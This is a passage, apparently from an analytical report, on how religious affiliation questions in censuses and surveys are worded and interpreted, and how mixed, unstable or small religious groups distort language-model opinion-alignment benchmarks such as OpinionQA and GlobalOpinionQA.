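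Field concludes that some people take "What is your religion?" to be about practice, and that the words "even if you are not currently practising" had made them comfortable answering "Christian". This is plausible, but he overstates it in writing that the change "can only mean" this, because the ONS changed the order of the list at the same time. In May 2008 the ONS had tested both versions of the question, and 18% reported no religion with the extra words and 17% without them. That test was too small to rule out a modest effect, but it doesn't support his explanation.

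The questions that come before also matter. In 2001 and 2021 the census asked about religion straight after ethnicity, which may have led people to think of family background. When the government proposed the religion question in 1999, it said it wanted to learn the religion of ethnic minorities, particularly those with origins in the Indian subcontinent. So someone who answered "Christian" because their parents were Christian was interpreting the question much as the government had intended.

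One person often fills in the census form for the whole household, so some people never answer the question themselves, whereas BSA interviews each respondent directly. In an April 2011 poll by Ipsos MORI, 18% said that someone else had answered the census question for them, and in about a third of those cases the other person had not checked with them.

Campaigners try to change what people take the religion question to mean. Humanists UK, under its former name, ran a campaign before the 2011 census with the slogan "If you're not religious, for God's sake say so". In 2021 it advised people who neither believe nor practise to tick "No religion". Statistics offices may define the question differently. The Australian Bureau of Statistics explains in *ABS reminds Australians to answer the religion question* (2026), a statement about campaigns to influence that year's census, that it measures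 which religion a person associates with, which may differ from what they practise. A woman who was christened but has no Christian beliefs and never goes to church should tick "No religion" according to the British campaign, but she could reasonably name a church under the Australian definition.

### Pew's revision of 2007

OpinionQA's religious groups come from a question that the Pew Research Center has changed several times. Pew's *Religion and religious affiliation* describes the older version, in which telephone interviewers asked for a person's "religious preference" and read out Protestant, Roman Catholic, Jewish, Mormon and Orthodox. Pew added Muslim in 2003. None of the options was for people without a religion, who had to say so unprompted to a stranger in a largely religious country. About 12% of respondents did so in 2006.

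In 2007, after testing several approaches, Pew added Hindu, Buddhist, atheist, agnostic and "nothing in particular" to the answer options for its religion question. The share with no religion rose by a third, to 16%. Some of the increase may have been real, since Americans were becoming less religious, but it was too fast for that to be the main explanation. Pew attributes it to people who were only loosely attached to a religion and said so when given the option.

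Pew added five of OpinionQA's twelve religious groups to its standard religion question only in 2007. The people in OpinionQA mostly answered online, without an interviewer. Their question ends with "if any", which makes it easier to report having no religion, but the options for atheists, agnostics and "nothing in particular" still come late in the list.

Pew's staff also classify people who find no suitable option and write in an answer, assigning them to existing categories where they can. "Christian" and "just a Christian" are perhaps the most common replies, and Pew usually counts the people who give them as Protestant, along with Quakers, Mennonites and Seventh-day Adventists. This keeps many people out of the "Other" category, but it also gives some a label they had seen and not chosen. About 2% remain under "Other", including Unitarian Universalists and anyone who lists two religions.

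A small change in wording can greatly alter the estimated size of a small religious group. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints would prefer that people stop calling its members Mormons, so Pew tested an option that gave only the church's official name. The change nearly doubled the usual estimate. Pew's researchers suspected that other Christians had read only the words "Church of Jesus Christ" before choosing that option, and Pew kept the old label. If the researchers were right, almost half of the people a benchmark counted as Mormon under the new wording would have belonged to other churches.

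The question can also miss people who do identify with a group. In its 2019–2020 study of Jewish Americans, Pew also counted people who answer "atheist", "agnostic" or "nothing in particular" but consider themselves Jewish in some other way and had a Jewish parent or upbringing. They made up 27% of the Jewish Americans in the study, and Pew's standard question alone would have classified them as having no religion. OpinionQA's score for Jews therefore leaves them out and covers only people who name Judaism as their religion.

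### The missing American census figure

The United States has no official count of religious affiliation that could show which survey wording is most accurate. Since 1976, federal law has barred the Census Bureau from forcing anyone to disclose their religious beliefs or membership in a religious body, and the census does not ask about religion. Pollsters can compare their respondents' age, sex and race with census figures, but they can compare religion only with other surveys.

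A religion question on the US census would only partly solve this problem. Britain's census has one, but it still cannot settle whether 27% or 48% of adults had no religion in 2011, because the two figures come from different questions. A census can, however, show whether a survey has reached the right people, provided that the survey repeats the census wording. The ONS survey that did so in 2011–12 found 28% with no religion, within a point of the census, while YouGov's poll with the same wording was 13 points away. American pollsters have no such test for whether a sample has too many or too few religious people.

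### Religion as organised religion in China and Japan

Translating the question can change it more than any rewording in English. The usual Chinese word for religion is *zongjiao*, which scholars adopted in the early 20th century to translate Western texts. Pew Research Center's *Measuring Religion in China* explains that the word refers mainly to organised religion, with clergy and official oversight. The Chinese government recognises five *zongjiao*: Buddhism, Catholicism, Islam, Protestantism and Taoism. Most people regard honouring ancestors or worshipping a local sea goddess as custom, and the state bans some other practices as superstition.

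The 2018 Chinese General Social Survey asked people for their *zongjiao xinyang*, or religious belief, where *xinyang* suggests a firm commitment. Only 10% named a religion, so by this measure nine in ten Chinese adults have none. Questions about particular beliefs and practices give a very different picture:

| What people reported | Share of Chinese adults | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Buddhism as their religious belief | 4% | General Social Survey, 2018 |
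| Praying for good fortune at a temple or similar site in the past year | 24% | General Social Survey, 2018 |
| Burning incense at least a few times a year | 26% | Family Panel Studies, 2016 |
| Believing in Buddha or a bodhisattva (an enlightened being in Buddhism) | 33% | Family Panel Studies, 2018 |
| Believing in *fengshui*, the arrangement of spaces for harmony | 47% | Family Panel Studies, 2018 |
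| Visiting a family grave in the past year | 75% | General Social Survey, 2018 |

In China, about eight times as many people believe in Buddha or a bodhisattva as call themselves Buddhist. A benchmark that scored a model against "Chinese Buddhists" could therefore use either a small, committed minority or a third of the country.

The broadest measures probably count too many people as religious. Someone can visit a grave without praying there, and some Chinese Christians visit graves but deliberately avoid making offerings. The surveys have no question about whether people see anything spiritual in these customs. The 10% figure is probably too low even for organised religion. The government restricts religious groups and has detained many Muslims, so people have good reason to hide their faith from an interviewer. Foreign organisations cannot easily check the figure, since China does not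 allow Pew to run surveys there.

The same problem arises in Japanese and Korean, because *shūkyō* and *jonggyo* also refer mainly to organised religion. In the World Values Survey, which supplies some of GlobalOpinionQA's questions, 5% of people in Japan and 10% in South Korea call religion very important in their lives, compared with a median of 48% across 32 places. Yet many people in both countries visit shrines or make offerings to ancestors without thinking of themselves as having a religion. We therefore can't assume that every South Korean who reported no religion in the data that Shankar and colleagues used lives without religious practice, as a British atheist might.

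The World Values Survey asks whether people belong to a religion or denomination and, if so, which one. Its standard list names Roman Catholics, Protestants, Orthodox Christians, Jews, Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists, and leaves everyone else to residual options. The question uses the same strict idea of belonging as BSA, and its list omits Taoism, Shinto and folk religion. A researcher who wanted to divide GlobalOpinionQA's countries by religion would have to start from these answers, at least for the questions that come from this survey.

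### Sarna and the Indian census

In India the dispute is about which faiths should have their own census code. Hindus, Muslims, Christians, Sikhs, Buddhists and Jains each have one. Sarna, a faith of Adivasis (indigenous peoples) in eastern India, does not. Its followers must write it in under other religions or choose one of the six. Jagran's *संथाल समाज की हुंकार*, a Hindi newspaper report, describes a campaign among the Santhal, one of these peoples, to send a million letters to the president and the prime minister asking for a Sarna code.

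A longer list can also create errors. The Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026), citing The Hindu, reports that India's online census form briefly offered 287 "other" religions in November 2026. The entries included Shia, Sunni, Methodist and Pentecostal, according to a media report shared by an opposition politician and described in The New Indian Express' *Congress says Census 2027 turning out to be 'farce'* (2026). The list disappeared after journalists asked the Home Ministry about it. A Sunni who chose "Sunni" would have been recorded as belonging to a religion other than Islam unless census staff later corrected the entry.

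The results will not be available until after the population count, which runs from 25 January to 28 February 2027 in most of the country, according to Hindustan Times' *Census 2027* (2026).

### The case for leaving a question alone

Statisticians often keep a question they know is flawed. Before the 2011 census, the ONS tested four alternatives to "What is your religion?" and consulted the organisations that use its data. Most apparently preferred the 2001 wording, because a new question would have made it impossible to tell how much religion had changed in ten years. The ONS kept that wording and changed only the "none" option, to "no religion".

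A change in wording can mislead anyone who looks only at a survey's results. In the household survey, the share with no religion jumped from 22% to 27% in early 2011, and a reader might conclude that Britain had suddenly become less religious. Similarly, if Pew reworded its question, a model's benchmark score for Protestants could rise or fall even though neither the model nor any respondent's opinion had changed.

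The meaning of a question can change even when its wording stays the same. The census question barely changed between 2001 and 2021, but BRIN calculates that the Christian share would have fallen only to 54% by 2021 if the only cause had been older generations dying and younger ones replacing them. It fell to 46% because many people who had once ticked "Christian" no longer did.

Comparability between countries is a weaker argument for fixed wording. Researchers can use a single questionnaire to compare Japan with Brazil, but the Japanese *shūkyō* and the Portuguese *religião* cover different things, so identical questions can still measure different things. Field argues that, for Britain, no wording is right or wrong and researchers need several measures of religion. OpinionQA takes a small step towards this by grouping people by attendance at services as well as by affiliation. But it scores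 the two separately, so Catholics who go to Mass every week and those who never go count towards the same average.

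## People who share a religious label but little else

Religious labels can fit people poorly in three ways. Some people reject every label on the list. A man who believes in God but dislikes churches may tick "nothing in particular" because every other option seems wrong. Some people accept a label but give it their own meaning, like a woman who never goes to Mass but calls herself Catholic because her grandparents were Italian. Others change their label from one survey to the next, although their beliefs stay the same. A better list of options might help the man who dislikes churches, but it wouldn't help the Catholic woman, whose answer is already accurate, and it probably wouldn't stop someone from wavering between two answers.

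### What American nones believe

Only 2% of American adults did not answer the religion question in a survey from the first half of 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Religious affiliation*. Another 28% were "nones", people who say they are atheist, agnostic or "nothing in particular". PRRI (2026), a research institute that studies American religion, also found that 28% were nones among 40,000 adults in 2025. This share has hardly moved in recent years, and Cooperman (2026), in *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults*, found no clear evidence that any generation had become more religious.

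*Religious 'Nones' in America* (Smith, Tevington and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed description of this group. Its main survey, from the summer of 2023, included 3,317 nones, of whom 17% were atheists, 20% agnostics and 63% "nothing in particular". The last column of the table shows people who name a religion.

| | Atheist | Agnostic | Nothing in particular | All nones | Name a religion |
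|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in God as described in the Bible | under 1% | 3% | 20% | 13% | 73% |
| Believe in some other higher power | 22% | 64% | 63% | 56% | 24% |
| Believe in neither | 77% | 32% | 14% | 29% | 2% |
| Are Democrats or lean that way | 78% | 71% | 54% | 62% | 41% |
| Call themselves liberal | 65% | 56% | 31% | 42% | 17% |
| Have a college degree | 48% | 48% | 27% | 35% | 34% |
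| Voted in 2022 (citizens only) | 50% | 49% | 32% | 39% | 51% |

Most people with no religious affiliation ("nones") are not atheists, and most believe in some higher power. Among nones, 23% believe in God or another higher power, souls, heaven, hell and something beyond the natural world, while about 19% believe in none of these. A survey that reports only "no religion" gives both groups the same label.

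Their reasons for having no religion also differ. Doubt about religious teachings or disbelief in God is an important reason for 91% of atheists, but only 55% of people who are "nothing in particular". Among all nones, 47% cite a dislike of religious organisations and 30% cite bad experiences with religious people, so the man who believes in God but dislikes churches is not unusual. The name "nones" doesn't describe him well, and Smith and colleagues mention that the sociologist Glenn Vernon criticised it in 1968 for defining people by what they are not.

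OpinionQA solves part of the problem by keeping atheists, agnostics and people who are "nothing in particular" separate. In April 2026, Pew Research Center asked Americans how much President Trump stands up for people with their religious beliefs. Among atheists, 76% answered "a little" or "not at all", compared with 70% of agnostics and 45% of the "nothing in particular" group. The figure for all nones was 56%, which differs from each group's figure by at least 11 points. But "nothing in particular" is itself a very mixed group, with more believers in the God of the Bible than people who believe in no higher power.

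### Nones in other countries

The differences between countries are larger still. Evans, Lesage and Corichi (2025), in *Many Religious ‘Nones’ Around the World Hold Spiritual Beliefs*, compared nones in 22 countries, using Pew surveys from 2023 and 2024 with more than 10,000 nones in total. The share who believe in God was 92% in Brazil, 77% in South Africa, 62% in Argentina, 18% in Australia, 10% in Sweden and 9% in Hungary. In the United States it was 45%. (This is lower than the 70% who believe in God or a higher power because it leaves out people whose higher power is not one they would call God.)

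Other beliefs vary almost as much. The share of nones who think there is definitely or probably life after death ranges from 19% in Hungary to 65% in Peru. In most of the countries, 20% to 40% believe that the spirits of ancestors can help or harm them, but in South Africa 81% do. Interview method can't be the main explanation for these differences. People may admit to different things in person than by telephone, and interviewers visited people in Brazil and South Africa but telephoned those in Sweden. However, the Hungarian interviews were also in person.

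Evans and colleagues also counted the consistently secular nones, who reject God, an afterlife and anything spiritual beyond the natural world. This group makes up a little over half of nones in Sweden (28% of all adults, out of the 52% who are nones), just over a quarter in the United States (8% out of 29%) and a tenth in Mexico (2% out of 20%).

People who name a religion don't always believe in God either. Only 58% of Swedish Christians do, and a Brazilian with no religion is much more likely to believe than a Swede who identifies as Christian. Even among British atheists, 8% say they believe in God. Pooling nones from several countries would therefore combine people who may have nothing in common except the box they ticked. In some countries, such as China, the word for religion also covers less than it does in English.

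### Nones who name a religion a year later

Researchers need a panel survey, which interviews the same people more than once, to find out whether people keep their labels. Lim, MacGregor and Putnam (2010) used the Faith Matters panel in *Secular and Liminal*. Interviewers asked 3,108 American adults for their religious preference in 2006 and reached about 62% of them again in 2007. The options were Protestant, Catholic, another type of Christian, Jewish, some other religion and "nothing in particular".

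Of the 258 people in the panel who chose "nothing in particular" in 2006, 180 chose it again a year later and 78, or 30%, named a religion. Another 99 people switched from a religion to "nothing in particular". The total rose only from 258 to 279, so two surveys of different people would have shown almost no change. People could be switching at similar rates in recent years, even though the share has held steady at 28%.

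Lim and colleagues call people who were nones in only one of the two interviews "liminal nones", because they stand halfway in and halfway out of a religion. They found about as many liminal nones as stable ones, and got similar results from two other panels, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies.

| Panel | Time between interviews | None both times | None once |
|---|---|---|---|
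| Faith Matters, 2006–2007 | 1 year | 9.6% | 9.4% |
| General Social Survey, 2006–2008 | 2 years | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| National Election Studies, 1992–1996 | 2 or 4 years | 8.2% | 9.7% |

If these people were really converting or losing their faith, more of them should have changed over four years than over one. The table shows little such increase. Within the election panel, 9.2% were liminal after two years and 10.2% after four.

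Most of these respondents also said their beliefs and practices had not changed in the past year. Among those who went from no religion to a religion, 85% reported no change and only 8% said they had become more religious. Among those who went from a religion to none, 92% reported no change and 2% said they had become less religious. Lim and colleagues estimate that true converts are well under 10% of liminal nones.

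That estimate may be a little low. Among liminal nones, 37% reported attending services less often in the year when they said they had no religion, while 21% reported attending more often. If the answers had varied only at random, the two figures should have been about equal. Either some of these people had changed a little, or they described their churchgoing in a way that fitted the label they had just given. Most of the changes were small, such as from "less than once a year" to "about once or twice a year".

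Liminal nones also differ from stable nones in ways that matter for an opinion survey. More than 80% have some belief in God, and 41% attend services at least several times a year, whereas almost 60% of stable nones never attend. Liminal nones are more liberal than people who name a religion both times and more conservative than stable nones. A single survey cannot distinguish the two groups. Lim and colleagues suggest following up by asking nones whether they feel any attachment to a religion, much as pollsters ask political independents which party they lean towards.

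Nones were less likely than others to take part in the panel's second interview, mostly because many of them were young, single men. Weighting for this gives 11.5% stable and 10.7% liminal nones, still nearly an even split. A more serious problem is that all three panels ended by 2008, when nones were far less common than they are now. Among Faith Matters respondents under 30, stable nones already outnumbered liminal ones by more than two to one. If that generation has kept this pattern, liminal nones probably make up a smaller share of the 28% today than of the nones in 2007.

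Some people change labels because the list doesn't suit them. A Baptist, for example, might tick "Protestant" one year and "another type of Christian" the next without changing religion. Only 52% of those who chose "another type of Christian" in 2006 did so again in 2007. Most of the others switched to "Protestant" or "some other religion", and a majority of these gave the same denomination in both interviews.

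### Longer panels in the United States and Britain

In *Plenty of the 'Nones' Actually Head Back to Church* (Christianity Today, 2018), the political scientist Ryan Burge followed a panel of 9,500 Americans from 2010 to 2014. Among those who began as "nothing in particular", 62% gave the same answer four years later, 20% had become atheists or agnostics, 13% Protestants and 4% Catholics. These figures leave out some smaller religions; with all religions included, 42% of the group had changed their answer.

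Agnostics changed even more. Only 55% were still agnostic in 2014, but almost all of those who left became atheists or "nothing in particular". Fewer than 5% became Protestant or Catholic. A survey that combines all nones would miss most of this movement and make agnostics look very stable.

Burge's analysis covers only the labels of people who became Protestant or Catholic, so it can't show that they "returned to the church", as he puts it. Some no doubt did, but most of the people in Faith Matters who made the same change said that nothing else about their religion was different.

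The 1970 British Cohort Study, which has followed people born in that year since birth, helps show how much of this movement is real. In *Religious involvement over the life course*, Voas found that 28% changed their answer on whether they belonged to a religion between 1996 and 2012. Between 2004 and 2012, 23% changed their answer on whether they had had a religious upbringing, even though their childhoods were already over by 2004.

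People answer a question about a fixed fact almost as inconsistently as one about their current identity, which suggests that much of the 28% is not real change. The comparison is rough because the study changed the format of both questions between interviews, and that alone affects the answers. People may also adjust their memories. Among people who said in 2004 that they were not raised in a religion, 76% of those who had a religion by 2012 then said they had been raised in one, compared with 25% of those who had none. Voas suggests that the people who changed their answers may have made their past fit their present, or that their religious upbringing was too slight to describe with a yes or no.

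He also cites the British Household Panel Survey, in which 27% of people gave a different religious label in 1999 than in 1991, although the overall share of each label did not change.

### Catholic or Jewish "aside from religion"

In its 2023–24 Religious Landscape Study, Pew Research Center asked people their religion and also whether they considered themselves Catholic, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist "aside from religion", for example because of their ethnicity, culture or family. *Identifying with a religion because of culture, ethnicity or family background* (2025) reports that 19% of American adults are Catholic by religion and another 12% are Catholic only in this second sense. Catholics could therefore be 19% or 31% of American adults, depending on whether the second group is counted.

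Among the 12%, 57% grew up Catholic, and 62% either grew up Catholic or have a Catholic spouse or partner. By present religion, 51% are religiously unaffiliated and 39% belong to other Christian churches. That 51% is about 6% of all adults, so roughly one in five unaffiliated adults also identifies as Catholic in some way. The standard religion question doesn't record this, so a lapsed Catholic who still feels Catholic and a person whose family has had no religion for three generations both appear as "nothing in particular".

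Jewish identity is harder to classify. About 3% of adults consider themselves Jewish, but not by religion, which is more than the share who name Judaism as their religion. Adding them all to a Jewish group would be a mistake, because slightly more than half are Christians, only 11% grew up in the Jewish religion, and 35% also feel attached to at least one of the other religions on the list. Counting only nones with a Jewish parent, as the Pew Research Center does in its studies of American Jews, shrinks the group from 3% of adults to 0.6%. Some rule like this is necessary, but any rule will override how some people describe themselves.

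Pew did not ask whether people considered themselves Protestant aside from religion, so its data don't show which people have no faith but feel Lutheran because of their family.

In Religion Unplugged's *Religion As Cultural Identity*, Burge points out that two people can also choose the same religion for completely different reasons. One person who ticks "Jewish" attends synagogue every week, and another hasn't practised since childhood. He welcomes Pew's new question as a way to separate religious from cultural identity. But it does this only for people who didn't name the religion in question, because those who did weren't asked the follow-up about it (or, if they answered on paper, Pew ignored their reply). The 19% who are Catholic by religion still include both devout Catholics and the woman with the Italian grandparents.

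In Pew's 2013 survey of Jews, 62% said that being Jewish was mainly about culture or ancestry, and 15% said it was mainly about religious belief, according to Religion News Service.

Some religious labels predict belief in God much better than others. In Voas's British cohort, at age 42, 21% of people in the mainstream Protestant churches or with no particular denomination were atheists or agnostics, and only 16% believed in God without doubts. The share who believed without doubts was 33% among Catholics and 88% among Muslims, though there were only 82 Muslims. So the complaint that a label means different things to different people is much stronger for "Church of England" than for "Muslim", at least for belief in God.

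### The case for keeping the labels

Most people in the larger religions answer consistently. In Faith Matters, 86% of Protestants and 92% of Catholics gave the same answer a year later, as did 43 of the 47 Jews. In Burge's panel, only about 10% of Protestants, Catholics and Jews changed their answer over four years. More people change religion over a lifetime. Religion Unplugged's *Most Americans Stick With Childhood Faith* reports Pew's finding that 35% of American adults have left the religion they grew up in. Such changes don't undermine a survey, which only has to record people's religion at the time.

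People with different religious labels also tend to differ widely in opinion. In the data from Smith and colleagues, 72% of evangelical Protestants are Republicans or lean Republican, compared with 19% of atheists. Affiliation would be a sensible choice if a pollster could ask only one question about a person's religion, and the case for dropping it altogether is weak.

These replies are less convincing for "nothing in particular", the label of more than one in six Americans, because so many people who choose it later switch to another. They also don't address the complaint about meaning. The woman with the Italian grandparents may say "Catholic" in every survey for the rest of her life, but that wouldn't show what she believes.

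Some stable labels also combine groups with opposite politics. While 72% of evangelicals lean Republican, 84% of people in historically Black Protestant churches lean Democratic. OpinionQA labels both groups "Protestant". Protestants are more divided in party leaning than religiously unaffiliated people, whose three subgroups all lean Democratic.

Some behaviour is more closely tied to taking part in a religion than to identifying with one. Among Americans with a religion, 41% of those who attend services at least once a month had volunteered in the past year, compared with 17% of those who attend less often or never. The rate was also 17% among Americans with no religious affiliation.

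## How mixed and unstable labels distort the scores

When one label covers people who disagree, as "Protestant" does in OpinionQA, the group's score tends to rise, because a model's answers can fall between theirs and look close to the group's overall. When people choose a label that doesn't suit them, or change labels from year to year, groups look more alike than they are. Having few respondents lowers a group's score, because chance variation in the sample counts against the model. Simple arithmetic shows how large these effects can be, and there are some signs of them in OpinionQA's 2023 results.

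### Why mixed groups score higher

Suppose half of a group answers 1 on a four-option question and the other half answers 4, while a model spreads its answers evenly over all four options. OpinionQA's formula gives the model 0.83 against the whole group, but only 0.50 against either half.

Cumulative shares make the reason easier to see. A cumulative share is the proportion of people who chose a given option or a lower one. For ordered answers, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the differences between two sets of cumulative shares, ignoring plus and minus signs. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, use this formula. For the invented example it gives:

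| | Answer 1 | Answer 1 or 2 | Answer 1, 2 or 3 | Distance from model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 25% | 50% | 75% | | |
| People who answer 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| People who answer 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Whole group | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The model's cumulative shares are too low for the people who answer 1 and too high for the people who answer 4. These errors partly cancel out in the whole group.

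The same thing can happen in any group with two parts. If part 1 makes up a share p of the group and F stands for a cumulative share, then

F(group) − F(model) = p · [F(part 1) − F(model)] + (1 − p) · [F(part 2) − F(model)]

If the brackets have opposite signs, they partly cancel. If they have the same sign, they simply add up. The model's error for the group is therefore never larger than the weighted average of its errors for the parts. Adding up the errors over all options and converting them to alignment scores gives

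A(group, model) ≥ p · A(part 1, model) + (1 − p) · A(part 2, model)

Mathematicians call a distance with this property convex. The inequality holds for any number of parts, so a benchmark with a few broad groups will tend to produce higher scores than one with many narrow groups, even with the same model, questions and respondents.

Merging two parts of a group can raise the score by at most 2p(1 − p) times the distance between them on the 0-to-1 scale, where p is one part's share of the merged group. The gain reaches this limit when the model matches the merged group exactly. For two equal halves, the limit is half the distance between them, so if their alignment with each other is 0.90, merging can add up to 0.05. That is more than the 0.043 separating OpinionQA's highest-scoring religious group from its lowest with the model ada. If one part is only a tenth of the group, the limit falls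 to 0.018.

Merging groups does not raise a model's score when the model puts all its probability on one option. Such a model's cumulative shares are all either 0% or 100%. No group's shares can fall outside that range, so the model's errors for the different parts of a mixed group have the same sign and cannot cancel. Text-davinci-003, whose answers are typically almost this concentrated, should gain almost nothing from mixed groups. Models that state percentages can gain more because their answers are more spread out.

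### Country averages and the Jensen-Shannon distance

GlobalOpinionQA merges everyone in a country, but it uses a different distance, for which the guarantee is weaker. *Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2023) lists the Jensen-Shannon divergence among the f-divergences, a family of measures that are all convex. If Durmus and colleagues had used the divergence itself, merging could never have made the score worse than the average of its parts. They used its square root. This has a mathematical advantage, since the square root is a true metric and the divergence is not, as *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) explains. (In a true metric, a detour through a third distribution is never shorter than the direct route.) But taking the square root loses the simple guarantee. If d₁ and d₂ are the model's distances from the two parts, then

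d(group, model) ≤ √( p · d₁² + (1 − p) · d₂² )

The right-hand side is the root mean square of the two distances, which is at least as large as their ordinary average.

Merging can therefore either raise or lower a GlobalOpinionQA score. In the four-option example, the model's similarity is 0.26 with each half and 0.44 with the whole group, so merging raises the score. But if half a country answers yes, half answers no, and a model always answers yes, its similarity is 1 with the first half and 0 with the second, an average of 0.50. Its similarity with the whole country is 0.44, so merging lowers the score. OpinionQA's formula would have given exactly 0.50 for the whole country.

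If a model is about equally far from every part of a country, the root mean square is close to the ordinary average, so merging the parts can't distort the score much. The risk is greatest when the model is close to one part of the country and far from another, as it might be if its training text came mostly from one community.

### Mislabelled people and hidden differences

Some of the people labelled A may really belong with B, and the reverse. Let e be the share of those labelled A who belong with B, and f the share of those labelled B who belong with A. If the mislabelled people are typical of the group they belong to, the measured opinions are

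measured A = (1 − e) · A + e · B

measured B = f · A + (1 − f) · B

Subtracting one line from the other gives

measured A − measured B = (1 − e − f) · (A − B)

*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) uses this result to check whether an algorithm, such as one that predicts who will repay a loan, treats two groups equally when the group records contain errors. Its examples include survey respondents who hide their identity for fear of discrimination.

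Suppose that 70% of group A and 40% of group B support a policy, but 10% of the people labeled A belong to B (e) and 20% of the people labeled B belong to A (f). The survey will show support of 67% and 46%, so a real difference of 30 points is measured as 21. The Wasserstein distance between the groups also shrinks to 0.7 of its true value. If e and f add up to 1, the labels carry no information and the difference disappears.

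Pew's trial label for Mormons, the official name of their church, would have severely distorted comparisons with other Christians. If Pew's researchers were right about who chose it, almost half of those people were not Mormons (e was almost 50%). Very few Mormons would have been counted among the other Christians (f would be close to zero). The measured difference between the two groups would therefore have been little more than half of the real one.

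The formula needs some adjustment for liminal nones, who don't fully belong to either group. In the Faith Matters panel, 9.6% of people had no religion in both interviews and 9.4% in only one. If half of the liminal nones say "none" in any given survey, they make up about a third of the nones in that survey and about 5% of everyone else. The measured difference between the two groups then depends on what liminal nones think:

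| Opinions of liminal nones | Measured difference, as a share of the difference between stable nones and consistently religious people |
|---|---|
| Same as consistently religious people | 67% |
| Halfway between | 81% |
| Same as stable nones | 95% |

A value near the middle row seems most likely, since Lim and colleagues found that liminal nones are politically in between. The loss is probably smaller now than in 2006 and 2007.

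Mislabelling always makes two groups' opinions look more similar, but it can make a model's alignment scores for those groups look more different. If everyone in group A says yes, everyone in group B says no, and a model gives each answer a probability of 50%, the model scores 0.50 against both groups. But if 20% of the people labelled A really belong in B, the measured group A says yes only 80% of the time, so the model's score for A rises to 0.70 while its score for B stays at 0.50. A reader would wrongly conclude that the model favours A. The difference between the two scores can't exceed the measured distance between the groups, so this false difference can't be large when the groups mostly agree.

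### The penalty for small groups

One of OpinionQA's surveys, on global attitudes in 2021, had 2,596 respondents. According to Suh and colleagues, 0.7% of them were Muslim, which is about 18 people.

A sample this small can lower the score of an accurate model. If a population is evenly split on a yes/no question, a model that gives each answer 50% matches it perfectly and should score 1. But a random sample of 20 people will contain exactly ten who say yes only about 18% of the time. The sample is off by 9 percentage points on average, so the model's average score is 0.91. With 2,000 respondents, the average score is only about 0.009 below 1. For an evenly split question, this average loss is roughly 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of respondents, and unequal survey weights usually make it larger.

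Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem. Samples with too many yes answers and samples with too few both increase the distance, so the errors don't cancel when a benchmark averages over 1,498 questions. This follows from the same convexity that makes merged groups look good. *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances* (2022) describes the same upward bias in a related measure, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, when researchers calculate it from samples.

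The penalty is larger for more accurate models. With the same 20 respondents, a model that puts 60% on yes has a true distance of 0.10 and an average measured distance of 0.12. A model that puts 80% on yes has a true distance of 0.30, and the small sample adds less than 0.001 to it, because sampling errors that make this model look worse are almost entirely offset by errors that make it look better. As models improve, their scores for small groups such as Hindus and Muslims will therefore lag further behind their scores for Protestants, even if the models are equally accurate for all three.

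Suh and colleagues estimated how much of this noise there is in about 500 of OpinionQA's questions. They redrew each group's respondents at random 1,000 times, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and measured how far each new sample was from the original. The average distance is a floor that even a perfect model could hardly beat. It is 0.012 for White people and 0.016 for Democrats, but 0.079 for Hindus, 0.083 for Orthodox Christians and 0.089 for Muslims. (These figures appear to be on OpinionQA's 0-to-1 scale, since the paper's distance for an even spread, 0.178, corresponds to a plausible score of 0.82.)

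Suh and colleagues trained the model Llama-2-7B on answers to other Pew surveys, which reduced its distance from Democrats to 0.099 and from Muslims to 0.159. They calculated that training had closed 47% of the gap between the untrained model and the floor for Democrats, and 38% for Muslims. The model had therefore learned less about Muslims, but the raw distances exaggerate the difference.

Subtracting the floor from a distance would overcorrect, though. For the model that puts 80% on yes, the true distance is 0.30, but subtracting the floor for 20 respondents, 0.09, would leave 0.21. It is safer to report the floor next to the score, or to use larger samples where they exist. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares simulated answers with real ones from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. It has models imitate only a small sample of respondents but always calculates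 the human distributions from the full dataset.

### OpinionQA's residual groups

If mixing raises scores, residual groups should do well. Some of them do:

| Group | Rank with the other eight models | Rank with text-davinci-003 | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing in particular", of 12 religious groups | 1st or 2nd | 8th | 0.019 |
| "Other" religion, of 12 religious groups | 4th to 7th | 6th | 0.051 |
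| "Something else", of 4 party groups | 1st | 3rd | 0.026 |
| "Other" race, of 5 racial groups | 5th | 5th | 0.050 |

The ranks, which include ties, come from the results of Santurkar and colleagues. In their summary, they list Protestants and Roman Catholics as the religious groups closest to the four models without human feedback. They leave out "nothing in particular", which scored as high or higher with two of those models.

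Sampling noise can't explain why "something else" ranks high. Its noise floor is higher than that of Democrats, Republicans or independents, so noise should have lowered its rank. Noise may explain part of the lead that "nothing in particular" has over very small groups such as Orthodox Christians, but not why it does as well as Catholics, whose noise floor is 0.018.

The results for text-davinci-003 fit the merging explanation well. It should gain least from mixed groups, and it is the only model for which "nothing in particular" and "something else" lose their places near the top. But its lean towards liberal and educated people could also explain this, since its best-scoring religious groups, agnostics and atheists, are more liberal and better educated than people who are "nothing in particular". Results from a single model can't separate the two explanations.

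In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from a US census survey. Many models tended to choose whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers shuffled the options and averaged the results, the models without instruction training gave almost the same probability to every answer, whatever the question. The instruction-trained models' answers varied more, but were still closer to an even spread than to the American population's answers. All the models therefore seemed to represent whichever groups gave the most evenly spread answers.

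The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the test with the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. In OpinionQA, people over 65 and widowed people spread their answers less evenly across the options than any other age or marital group, which may be why they seemed so poorly represented. Three large chat models didn't fit the pattern until the researchers shuffled the answer options. The study predates current models and didn't ask models to state percentages.

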